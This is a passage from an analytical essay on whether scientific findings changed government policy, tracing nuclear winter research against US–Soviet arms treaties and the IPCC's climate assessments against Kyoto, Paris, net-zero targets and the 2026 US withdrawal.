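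Gorbachev was in a position to know, but greater concern does not necessarily change policy, and leaders may remember their motives selectively. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, gave a more specific explanation of the breakthrough. Until 1987 the Soviets would agree to deep cuts only if the United States limited its missile defense program, which Reagan refused to do. By then American scientists had exposed weaknesses in the program, and Congress had restricted it to research. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop linking the two issues. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly made a similar case, and Gorbachev soon dropped the condition.

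That December, the two leaders signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated 2,611 land-based missiles. The START treaty of 1991 would cut deployed strategic warheads by about half.

The American position had changed little on either subject. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and cutting the warheads on long-range missiles by about a third in 1982, before anyone had published a calculation of nuclear winter. The terms also fit the finding poorly. START left both countries with several thousand strategic warheads each, while a government trying to prevent a nuclear winter would have pushed for a total below Sagan's threshold, or at least for limits on the weapons most likely to burn cities.

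Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant impact on these reductions. They reviewed scientific studies, policy papers and government reports, so they could have missed any evidence in the Soviet leadership's own papers. The idea of nuclear winter clearly influenced public debate in the United States and also reached independent peace activists in the Soviet Union. It may have made Gorbachev more determined to reach an agreement he already wanted. There is much less support for the claim that it persuaded either government to accept terms it would otherwise have refused.

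### The dispute over smoke since 2007

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and their colleagues used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They found that weapons totaling little more than one megaton could lower the average global temperature by 1.25 °C for years and reduce precipitation by about 10%.

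The same group re-examined the effects of a war between the United States and Russia. With 150 million tonnes of smoke in the upper atmosphere, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and was still 4 °C below normal after a decade. These figures are averages for the whole planet, including the oceans, so they are not directly comparable with the larger 1983 figure, which was for land alone. The cooling lasted much longer in the newer models than in those of 1983.

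In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, challenged the results for a war between India and Pakistan. They used the same war scenario and climate model as a 2014 study by Michael Mills, a colleague of Toon and Robock, but simulated the fires in detail instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. In their simulation much less soot reached the stratosphere, and no nuclear winter followed.

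Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the area Los Alamos simulated contained too little fuel to represent the mass fires that would follow attacks on densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities. With more fuel, a firestorm might develop and carry the soot much higher.

Livermore scientists then ran their own simulations, published in 2020. They found more cooling than Los Alamos had, though it ended sooner than in Mills's study. They also varied the amount of fuel to see how it affected the height of the smoke.

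| Study | War | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turco, Sagan and colleagues, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | Northern land at about −20 °C after a month |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | US–Russian, 150 million tonnes of smoke | World 7–8 °C colder for years, with 45% less precipitation |
| Robock, Toon and colleagues, 2007 | India–Pakistan | World 1.25 °C colder for years |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India–Pakistan | World 1.1 °C colder in the first year and 1.6 °C colder after five |
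| Los Alamos, 2018 | India–Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years; no nuclear winter |
| Livermore, 2020 | India–Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than Mills found |

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes much of the disagreement to institutions. He argues that university scientists have usually found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, have played them down. He sides with the universities. His explanation may account for the tone of the dispute, and he is right that the laboratories could settle more of it by working with their critics. But it does not fit all the results. Livermore's internal 1983 study found severe cooling, and its 2020 study disagreed with the other weapons laboratory's. Researchers at either kind of institution can investigate how much fuel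 a city contains and how a large fire behaves.

### The 2025 National Academies report and the end of arms limits

In 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the evidence, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review did not decide between the rival studies. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the cooling from any particular war. It proposed that future studies use four standard cases: 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single detonation. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger exchanges than existing arsenals would allow.

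The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at each step, from the choice of targets to the effect on food supplies. It considered the fires and their smoke among the least understood parts. Researchers have better maps of fuel in forests than in cities, and the fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide to how modern buildings burn. The committee recommended that several groups run their models with the same inputs, as climate scientists do, to see which differences in the results come from the models and which from the assumptions.

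According to Ross's reading of the report, scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. A government deciding how many weapons to keep therefore faces nearly the same uncertainty that Weinberger described in 1985, though it has better models of what soot would do in the stratosphere.

The revival of nuclear winter research has had little visible effect on the nuclear powers. Scouras and colleagues found no sign of interest from the governments of India or Pakistan, the two countries in most of the new studies. Many states without nuclear weapons did cite the climatic danger when they adopted a treaty banning the weapons in 2017. A UN panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

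Meanwhile, the limits on American and Russian arsenals have lapsed. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Even while it was in force, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, or 3,100 in total, about 50% more than the top of Sagan's range.

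## The IPCC's 1995 finding of human influence and the Kyoto Protocol

Scientists could test predictions of global warming, unlike those of nuclear winter, against a century of thermometer readings. In 1990 the comparison was inconclusive. By November 1995 the evidence was stronger, and at a meeting of delegates from 96 countries in Madrid, the IPCC concluded that human activity was probably already affecting the climate. Two years later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on industrial countries' emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. The finding probably influenced the Clinton administration, but governments had agreed to negotiate limits before the Madrid meeting, and the US Senate objected to the treaty for reasons the finding did not address.

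### Why governments control the IPCC's summaries

In 1988 a conference in Toronto, where scientists outnumbered officials, called on the world to cut its emissions to 20% below their 1988 level by 2005. The conference had grown out of the work of a small independent advisory group. Conservatives in the Reagan administration feared more such demands from independent scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics history *International Cooperation* (2026). They preferred a panel appointed by governments, and that year two UN agencies created the IPCC.

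The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer experts in three working groups cover the climate, the effects of climate change and the possible responses. Other experts review their drafts. Government delegates then accept each long chapter as a whole and approve a short summary line by line, a procedure the IPCC formalized in 1993.

Because approval requires consensus, a single government can hold up a sentence. AIP believes some of the rule's designers hoped it would paralyze the panel. The rule favors cautious statements, but it also makes them hard to dismiss as the work of environmentalists, since oil-exporting states could have blocked them.

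### The 1990 report and the climate convention

The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of 1990 stated with certainty that emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and that this would warm the planet. It projected about 3 °C of further warming before the end of the 21st century if governments did little. Holding carbon dioxide at its existing concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%.

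In 1990, the IPCC's scientists could not say whether human-caused warming had begun. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the previous 100 years, roughly as models predicted, but natural variations could be just as large. Those variations might have caused most of the warming, or they might have hidden an even larger human effect. The scientists did not expect an unequivocal answer for at least a decade.

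Governments already disagreed about emissions limits in 1989. At a conference in the Netherlands that year, most of the 66 countries present wanted to freeze emissions by 2000 and then reduce them. The United States rejected any deadline, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union followed its lead.

After the 1990 report, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention. Participants from more than 150 states argued over binding targets, money and technology, according to the *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties for the Framework Convention* (1995). Western European governments wanted mandatory limits, but the United States would accept only voluntary ones. The 1992 convention therefore gave industrial countries a nonbinding aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

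AIP cites a historian of the negotiations who gave the IPCC's scientists much of the credit for the convention because their report undercut the American argument that uncertainty justified delay. The report did not persuade the United States to accept a limit, but if the historian is right, it made it harder to refuse a treaty altogether.

### The fingerprint method

According to the IPCC's 2001 Working Group I report, scientists in 1990 could not attribute the warming to human activity because climate models were crude, long records were scarce, and researchers knew too little about natural variability and about human influences other than greenhouse gases.

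The most important of these other influences was sulfate aerosols, fine particles that form from the sulfur in coal and oil smoke and reflect sunlight. Edwards and Schneider (1997) explained in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that models without these aerosols made two errors. They calculated that the world should have warmed by 1 °C over the past century, about twice as much as it had, and that the Northern Hemisphere should have warmed more than the Southern. Adding the aerosols, which mostly cool the industrial north, reduced both errors.

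A rise in the average temperature does not identify its own cause, because a brighter sun would also warm the planet. But each cause should leave a different pattern, or fingerprint. A brighter sun would warm the air at every height, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. Santer, Taylor and colleagues (1995), in *Towards the detection and attribution of an anthropogenic effect on climate*, looked for a fingerprint in surface temperatures:

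1. They ran a climate model with carbon dioxide near its preindustrial level and no sulfur pollution. They ran it again with roughly modern levels of carbon dioxide, of sulfur pollution, and of both. The differences from the first run gave the predicted patterns.
2. They subtracted the global average from the predicted and observed maps. This left only how much more or less each place had warmed than the world as a whole, so that an evenly warmed planet would show no pattern.
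3. They calculated how closely the observed map matched the predicted one for each year from 1910 to 1993. If a human influence was growing, the match should have improved.
4. Two other models had simulated 600 and 1,000 years of climate with no change in greenhouse gases, pollution, the sun or volcanoes. The team counted how often the match improved as much by chance in these simulations as it had in reality.

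The table shows how often natural variability alone produced an improvement at least as large as the one observed over the most recent 50 years. Where the two long simulations gave different results, it shows both.

| Season | Carbon dioxide alone | Carbon dioxide and sulfate |
|---|---|---|
| December–February | 74% and 77% | 66% and 56% |
| March–May | 25% and 23% | 19% and 20% |
| June–August | 22% and 9% | 3% |
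| September–November | 89% and 85% | 1% |
| Whole year | 42% and 34% | 8% and 4% |

Scientists usually treat a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The pattern for carbon dioxide alone never met this standard, but the combined pattern met it in summer and autumn, whichever simulation the team used. Part of the match came from places that had cooled, such as southeastern Europe and the east coast of the United States. Greenhouse gases alone would not explain this cooling.

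The team had run 50 such tests of the combined pattern, for different seasons and lengths of time, and five were significant. Chance alone would produce that many about one time in ten. The researchers also knew the strength of the aerosol effect only to within a factor of two, and nobody had checked whether the long simulations varied as much as the real climate does. They concluded that their analysis "supports but does not prove" a human influence, partly because they had not ruled out the sun and volcanoes as causes.

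The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* reported that the pattern of temperature change at different heights in the atmosphere did not match what the sun or volcanoes would cause. Records from tree rings, glaciers and ice cores suggested that a century-long warming of half a degree might occur naturally about once in a thousand years. From these records, Schneider estimated an 80% to 90% likelihood that natural variability had not caused the warming.

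Early critics objected that fingerprint studies were few and concentrated on surface temperature. *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding* (2020), a lecture by a participant in the 1995 report, describes how researchers later answered these objections by finding human fingerprints from the stratosphere to the deep ocean. Governments did not have this evidence when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol.

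### More certainty about the cause, less predicted warming

In its 1995 report, the IPCC also lowered its best estimate of warming between 1990 and 2100 to about 2 °C, a third below the estimate in its first report. The estimate fell because scientists had accounted for the cooling from aerosols, improved their treatment of the carbon cycle and assumed lower emissions, including of CFCs. They reduced the expected rise in sea level from 65 to 50 centimeters, and said they had too little data to tell whether extreme weather was changing worldwide.

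Suppose an official was 60% confident in 1990 that the models were right, and 80% confident in 1995. Multiplying confidence by predicted warming gives 1.8 °C in 1990 (0.6 × 3) and 1.6 °C in 1995 (0.8 × 2). The confidence figures are invented, but they show how a government could have found the science much more convincing and still expected no more harm than before. The finding was most likely to matter to a government that, like the United States, had given doubt about the science as its main reason for refusing limits.

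### The Madrid meeting

Delegates met in Madrid in late November 1995 and had three days to approve the summary of the scientific report. John Houghton, the British scientist who co-chaired the session, described it in *Madrid 1995* (2008). The session included 177 government delegates, 28 scientists and 14 representatives of outside groups. The most active outside group was the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby that worked closely with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters.

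The main dispute was over how to summarize chapter 8, on detection and attribution. Its lead author was Benjamin Santer, whom industry lobbyists later accused of improperly rewriting it. The chapter is full of warnings, including that statements about attribution are "inherently probabilistic in nature." *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997) collects many of them. Before the meeting, several governments, including the United States, had pointed out that the chapter's opening summary did not quite agree with its conclusions. The delegates asked the authors to correct this.

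Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted a weaker summary. They asked to change the opening of the scientists' draft sentence about the fingerprint studies from "More convincing evidence" to "Some preliminary evidence". Every other delegate who spoke in the hour and a half of debate disagreed. The meeting settled on "More convincing recent evidence" and allowed the two countries a footnote recording their dissent, which they later withdrew.

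Some developing countries also objected. The delegate from Kenya proposed dropping the chapter, so the chair invited the objectors to work on the text with its authors. Schneider, who sat next to the Kenyan, recalled that the delegate was hostile at first but was a trained scientist and followed the argument closely. The Saudis sent nobody to the drafting group, and when they renewed their objections in the full meeting, the Kenyan announced that he was now satisfied with the chapter. Schneider thought this intervention stopped the opposition from spreading. The delegate told him afterward that he was not sure his own government would approve. Schneider supported the chapter and was quoting the delegate from memory, but his story is unusually direct evidence of a government representative changing his mind after examining the science.

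Delegates spent more than an hour on the report's most famous sentence. The draft read, "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia considered this much too strong. Delegates tried "appreciable," "detectable" and "measurable" before accepting "a discernible human influence," to applause. Houghton credited the word to the British delegate, while AIP credits Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC. Houghton ran the session, so his account probably deserves more weight, although he published it 13 years later.

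"Discernible" meant only that scientists could see the influence, whereas "appreciable" would have implied that it was large. According to the same paragraph of the summary, they could not yet measure it well. The wording was just as careful in the final chapter, which AIP's magazine *Physics Today* quoted in August 1996: the evidence "now points towards" such an influence.

### Did Kyoto depend on Madrid?

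The introduction to Houghton's article describes Madrid as the meeting "without which there would be no Kyoto Protocol." Houghton's own, narrower view was that if the science had not survived the meeting, people would have questioned the IPCC's integrity and governments would have faltered over action such as the Kyoto Protocol.

The Madrid finding cannot explain why governments began negotiating new targets for industrial countries, because they had agreed to do so almost eight months earlier, at a meeting in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. At the time, the IPCC's official position was still that it could not attribute the warming to human influence. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* sets out the terms of the agreement, known as the Berlin Mandate. The targets would cover the period after 2000, with deadlines such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and developing countries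 would take on no new commitments.

The IPCC's finding could still have influenced what governments agreed. The Berlin Mandate left open whether the targets would be legally binding, and the United States had opposed binding targets since the Reagan years. On 17 July 1996, about six weeks after the IPCC published its full report, Timothy Wirth, the under secretary of state, told a conference in Geneva that the United States now supported "a realistic but binding target." He quoted the report at length and said "the science is convincing."

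Wirth's speech is better evidence than timing alone, but governments choose carefully which reasons to give in public. The Clinton administration had already been friendlier to climate policy than its predecessors. The voluntary approach was also failing: American emissions were rising, and the country was likely to miss the aim it had accepted in 1992. Edwards and Schneider, who defended the report against its critics, wrote that its exact influence on the American decision "cannot be known." The finding most likely gave a better argument to officials who already wanted a stronger treaty and removed the official reason for refusing one.

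The next day ministers presented the Geneva declaration, which the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (1996) traces to Wirth's statement. The declaration called for legally binding targets and significant overall reductions in emissions. In the text circulated by the climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 1996), the ministers endorsed the IPCC report as a scientific basis for "urgently strengthening action."

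Most ministers at Geneva supported a protocol and cited the IPCC's report as their reason, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High Level Segment*. But the conference took note of the ministers' declaration without adopting it. *Highlights of FCCC COP-2* (1996) recounts that Australia, a large coal exporter, objected to committing to binding targets before it knew what they would be. Raghavan (1996), in *Aiming Towards 'Legally-Binding Objectives'?*, reported that Japan was also among the countries opposing numerical targets. The conference did not settle how the negotiators should use the IPCC report either, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996).

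All these governments had the same scientific report, so the science cannot explain why their positions differed. The likely cost of emissions limits and the governments' earlier commitments explain this better. Western European governments had wanted mandatory limits since before the 1992 convention, and the finding gave them another argument for those limits.

If Saudi Arabia had succeeded in weakening the summary, Wirth would have lost his most useful quotation, and opponents of limits could have quoted the weaker text. But the Berlin negotiations would have continued, and scientists would still have published the fingerprint studies in journals. A treaty with weaker or voluntary targets seems a more likely result than no treaty.

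### The Senate's conditions

The American president can sign a treaty, but the country cannot ratify it unless two-thirds of the Senate agree. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal-mining state of West Virginia, had sponsored with the Republican Chuck Hagel. Senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement if either of two things was true:

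- It limited the emissions of industrial countries without also setting new limits for developing countries over the same period.
- It would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution was not legally binding, but it showed that a treaty based on the Berlin Mandate had almost no chance of ratification, because the mandate ruled out the commitments from developing countries that the Senate now required.

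The senators based their conditions on costs, jobs and the rapid growth of emissions in developing countries, not on doubt about human influence. Stronger evidence of that influence could not answer these objections and may even have reinforced the one about developing countries, since a senator who believed that emissions were dangerous had more reason to worry about leaving China's unlimited. Americans feared free riding, as they had with ozone, but this time influential analyses showed that the United States would lose even if every party complied.

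China and most other developing countries, by contrast, saw the industrial countries as the free riders, because they had released most of the extra carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and grown rich in the process. Developing countries therefore expected them to act first. Better estimates of how much humans had warmed the planet could not resolve this disagreement over how to divide the cost of stopping the warming.

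### What Kyoto required

At Kyoto in December 1997, the United States proposed that industrial countries return their emissions to 1990 levels, while the European Union wanted a 15% cut. The talks nearly collapsed. According to AIP, Vice President Al Gore flew in and pushed through a compromise.

Governments agreed that industrial countries would cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Each country had its own limit, and a country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to another.

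| Government | Position before Madrid | Position in 1996–97 | Kyoto limit, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Wanted mandatory limits | Wanted deep, binding cuts | 8% lower |
| United States | Accepted only voluntary limits | Administration accepted binding limits; Senate set conditions | 7% lower |
| Japan | Had opposed a deadline in 1989 | Opposed numerical targets at Geneva, then accepted one | 6% lower |
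| Australia | Had agreed in Berlin to negotiate targets | Objected to binding targets at Geneva, then accepted a lenient one | 8% higher |
| Saudi Arabia | Opposed strong statements and limits | Opposed the Madrid finding | None |
| China | Refused limits for developing countries | Unchanged | None |

Countries' individual limits reflected bargaining more than science. Nothing in the IPCC's findings implied that Australia should emit more while Japan emitted less. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, but its emissions had fallen far below that since the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could sell allowances without making new cuts.

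Even the overall target, a 5% cut by some countries, was hard to derive from the science. It was far smaller than the 60% cut that scientists had said in 1990 would hold carbon dioxide levels steady. But in 1995 they calculated that the world could eventually stabilize carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, well above the existing level, if global emissions returned to their 1990 level within about 40 years and then fell much further. Governments could therefore start slowly and still claim to be following the science.

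The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. The limits took legal effect in February 2005 without the United States.

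## IPCC assessments since 2001 and the climate agreements that followed

In January 2001, governments met in Shanghai and approved an IPCC summary that attributed warming to humans more firmly than the one they had argued over in Madrid. Two months later, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Over the next two decades, the IPCC became more certain with each assessment that humans were warming the planet, but climate agreements improved much less steadily.

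*IPCC* (McSweeney, 2021), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, lists the main conclusion on human influence from each assessment. The table gives shortened versions and adds the 2018 special report.

| Report | Conclusion on human influence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, third assessment | "Likely" that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | US rejection of Kyoto, March 2001 |
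| 2007, fourth assessment | "Very likely" that they caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Copenhagen summit, 2009 |
| 2013–14, fifth assessment | "Extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| 2018, special report on 1.5 °C | Humans had caused about 1 °C of warming since preindustrial times | Katowice conference, 2018; net-zero targets, 2019–21 |
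| 2021–23, sixth assessment | "Unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | First global stocktake, Dubai, 2023 |

The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "extremely likely" for at least 95%. In 2021, Luxembourg proposed the word "unequivocal". Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it, but Saudi Arabia accepted it after a small editorial change, and the governments approved the sentence containing the word.

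### Bush's rejection of Kyoto

Bush told a group of senators in March 2001 that he opposed the protocol because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had raised the same two objections in 1997. He also said that scientific knowledge was incomplete, and the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work.

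The academy replied in June that the IPCC's conclusion about the cause of the warming accurately reflected scientists' thinking. Bush cited the academy's report in a speech a few days later but still rejected the protocol. His government kept its position even after scientists it had chosen itself answered the doubt it had raised, so the doubt was probably not the deciding reason for the rejection.

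### Copenhagen, 2009

After the 2007 assessment, governments met in Bali and set a two-year deadline for negotiating a new agreement. The European Union wanted the text to include a range of emission cuts for industrial countries, 25% to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020, which the IPCC had taken from published studies. The United States refused, and the final text contained only a footnote with the page numbers where the range appeared.

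The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 produced no binding limits. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord in which each country would list its own target, and rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. A few governments, including those of Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to the accord, so the conference took note of it without adopting it.

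The 2009 Copenhagen Accord recognized "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. The IPCC had never recommended a limit, because how much harm to accept is a political choice. European governments had already adopted the 2 °C goal in 1996. The IPCC's stronger wording did not remove the main obstacles. The US Senate had not passed a law limiting emissions, and China, by then the largest emitter, still expected industrial countries to take on binding cuts first.

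### Why warming implies a fixed carbon budget

Before 2009, negotiators mostly discussed how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere should contain, or how far emissions should fall by a certain year. In 2009, several teams of researchers showed that the eventual warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that humans have emitted, and much less on when they emitted it. The IPCC adopted this finding in its 2013 report.

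Warming rises almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions because two effects roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans take up a smaller share of the carbon dioxide and heat, so more of both stays in the air. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by 0.45 °C.

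Any limit on warming therefore implies a fixed amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit, known as the carbon budget, and warming will not stop until net emissions reach zero. A government that halved its emissions and kept them there would only use up the budget more slowly.

In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated 2025 emissions at about 42 billion tonnes. It put the budget remaining from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C, at 170 billion tonnes. At the 2025 rate, emissions would use up that budget in about four years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half that rate, so they would have to reach zero in about eight years to stay within the budget.

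| Warming limit (50% chance) | Budget from 2026, billion tonnes | Years at the 2025 rate | Year of zero emissions after a straight-line fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 170 | 4 | 2034 |
| 1.7 °C | 525 | 12.5 | 2051 |
| 2 °C | 1,055 | 25 | 2076 |

If emissions in 2026 equal those of 2025, about 128 billion tonnes of the smallest budget will remain at the end of the year. These figures are uncertain because the IPCC's likely range for the warming from 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide is 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A further 0.1 °C might therefore correspond to anywhere from 160 billion to 370 billion tonnes. Cuts in methane and other greenhouse gases would increase the carbon dioxide budget.

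The carbon budget made the effect of delay easy to calculate, since each year of emissions at the existing rate used up a quarter of what remained for 1.5 °C. It also made the conflict between countries plainer, because the total is fixed and each tonne one country emits leaves less for the others. Governments have never agreed on how to divide the budget.

### Paris, 2015

In 2011, two years before the first part of the fifth assessment appeared, governments decided at Durban to conclude a new agreement by 2015. The timetable therefore came before the finding that people often credit for the treaty, as it had with the ozone hole and the Berlin Mandate.

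The assessment's influence is more visible in the treaty's aims. Governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C, to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C, and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of the century. That balance fits the carbon budget, under which warming continues until net emissions reach zero. The UN climate convention of 1992 had aimed only to stabilize greenhouse gas concentrations at a safe level.

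Bargaining shaped the Paris Agreement's obligations more than science did. Each government sets its own target and submits a new one every five years, but the agreement does not oblige it to meet the target. For this reason, President Obama maintained that the agreement did not need the Senate's approval, according to law professor Michael Gerrard in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on American withdrawals from climate bodies. Setting their own targets also suited China and India, which had refused limits negotiated by others.

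A government could join the Paris Agreement by promising what it already preferred to do, so almost universal membership is weak evidence that the science had changed what governments wanted. Governments also knew that their pledges fell short. In the decision that adopted the agreement, they noted that the pledges would lead to emissions of 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, whereas keeping warming below 2 °C would require reducing emissions to about 40 billion.

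### The difference between 1.5 and 2 degrees

Small island states had pressed for the 1.5 °C limit for years. Governments included it in the Paris Agreement before scientists had studied it closely, and then asked the IPCC to report on it. The report could not have led governments to adopt the limit, but it could affect how seriously they took it.

Most earlier studies had compared a world with strong climate policy to one without. A government choosing between two limits needs to know something narrower, which is how much harm the last half degree would do. The IPCC's special report of October 2018 gave estimates of this, along with the cuts that each limit would require:

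| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
| Share of people in severe heat waves at least once every five years | 14% | 37% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45% lower | About 25% lower |
| Net-zero carbon dioxide emissions | About 2050 | About 2070 |

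Every government at the IPCC's meeting in South Korea, including those of the United States and Saudi Arabia, accepted the summary of this report. Two months later, at the annual UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Decisions there require consensus, so the session ended without an agreed text. At the end of the conference, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use it.

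Neither "welcoming" nor "noting" the report would have obliged any country to cut emissions. But a conference that welcomed it would have found it harder to dismiss the need for a 45% cut by 2030 as opinion, and the American delegation explained that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. All four objectors were major oil producers. They had not blocked the same findings when the IPCC presented them as science, but they resisted when other governments wanted to base policy on them. This is good evidence that states contest findings that might bind them, though it covers only four states over one week.

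Similar complaints continued at preparatory talks in June 2026, where some nations accused a "small group of fossil fuels interests" of attacking the science, according to AFP's *Nations allege 'attacks' on science at key climate talks* (2026).

### The wave of net-zero targets

Governments adopted net-zero targets in quick succession after the IPCC's 2018 report. Britain put a 2050 target into law in June 2019, and European Union leaders endorsed the same target in December. In 2020 China announced a target of 2060, and Japan and South Korea chose 2050. The United States adopted a 2050 target under President Biden, and India announced a target of 2070 in November 2021.

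The report's influence is easiest to trace in Britain. A week after it appeared, the government asked its official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, whether the country should change its target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The committee recommended net zero the following May, and Parliament agreed within two months. The committee also found that clean technology had become so much cheaper that net zero would cost 1% to 2% of national income in 2050, the same as Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the 80% cut. So British ministers learned at the same time that the harm was worse and that avoiding it cost less than they had thought, much as the ozone negotiators did in 1989.

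China and India chose different net-zero dates, and neither chose 2050, the report's date for 1.5 °C. Both governments adopted the idea of net zero but set their own terms. A government also gives up very little by announcing a target several decades away, so these announcements are weaker evidence of a country's payoffs than the power plants it is building.

### Certainty about the cause and the payoff from cutting emissions

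Between 2001 and 2021 the IPCC advanced mainly in attribution, while its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide changed much less. In 1979 an American panel put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The new range gave governments that had been hoping for 1.5 °C reason to expect more harm, but not those already planning for 3 °C.

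In the two-state example from the first section, twenty years of growing certainty alone would not have changed a state's ranking of its options. Suppose a cut costs a state 10 and spares each state 9 if humans are causing the harm, and nothing if they are not. The expected benefit to the state that makes the cut is 5.9 with 66% confidence, as in 2001, 8.6 with 95% confidence, as in 2013, and 9 with complete certainty. Each is less than the cost of 10, so the state would not cut alone, although it would gain from an enforceable treaty at all three levels. If the cost fell to 5, however, the state would gain by cutting alone even at the 2001 level of confidence.

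Costs have fallen by more than that for some technologies. Between 2010 and 2019, the unit cost of solar power and of lithium-ion batteries fell by about 85%, and that of wind power by about 55%, according to the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. Unlike the growing certainty, these cost reductions explain why governments that rejected binding limits in 2009 were building solar and wind farms on a huge scale ten years later. China had another reason, because it makes most of the world's solar panels and profits when other countries buy them.

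Cheap technology and climate science overlap as explanations, though. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany and other countries, concerned in part about the climate, subsidized them when they were expensive. The early IPCC reports may therefore have had some of their effect on other governments years later, by helping to lower the price of solar panels. Falling costs also do not explain why so many governments chose 2050, a date that comes from the science.

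A threshold for catastrophe could in theory have changed rankings more than either, but the IPCC became less certain about this. In 2013 it put the chance that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse this century at no more than 10%. In 2021, as McSweeney points out, it had only "medium confidence" that this would not happen. The change is alarming, but governments cannot learn from it where the threshold lies, and Barrett found that they need to know this to coordinate.

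### The first global stocktake

The Paris Agreement requires governments to review their collective progress every five years. The first of these reviews, known as global stocktakes, ended in Dubai in December 2023. Governments there recognized the IPCC's finding that holding warming to 1.5 °C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. They also called on one another to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Five years after Katowice, every government had accepted a decision that included such figures, though each could still decide what to contribute.

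The UN's annual emissions report of October 2026 projected 2.6 °C of warming this century if countries carry out their pledges, more than the previous year's report had projected. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) states that the UN report found that the United States had made greater warming more likely by abandoning its pledge.

### The American withdrawal

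President Trump, who has called global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world," took the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Three weeks earlier he had ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 convention and the IPCC. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the official notice, gives 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

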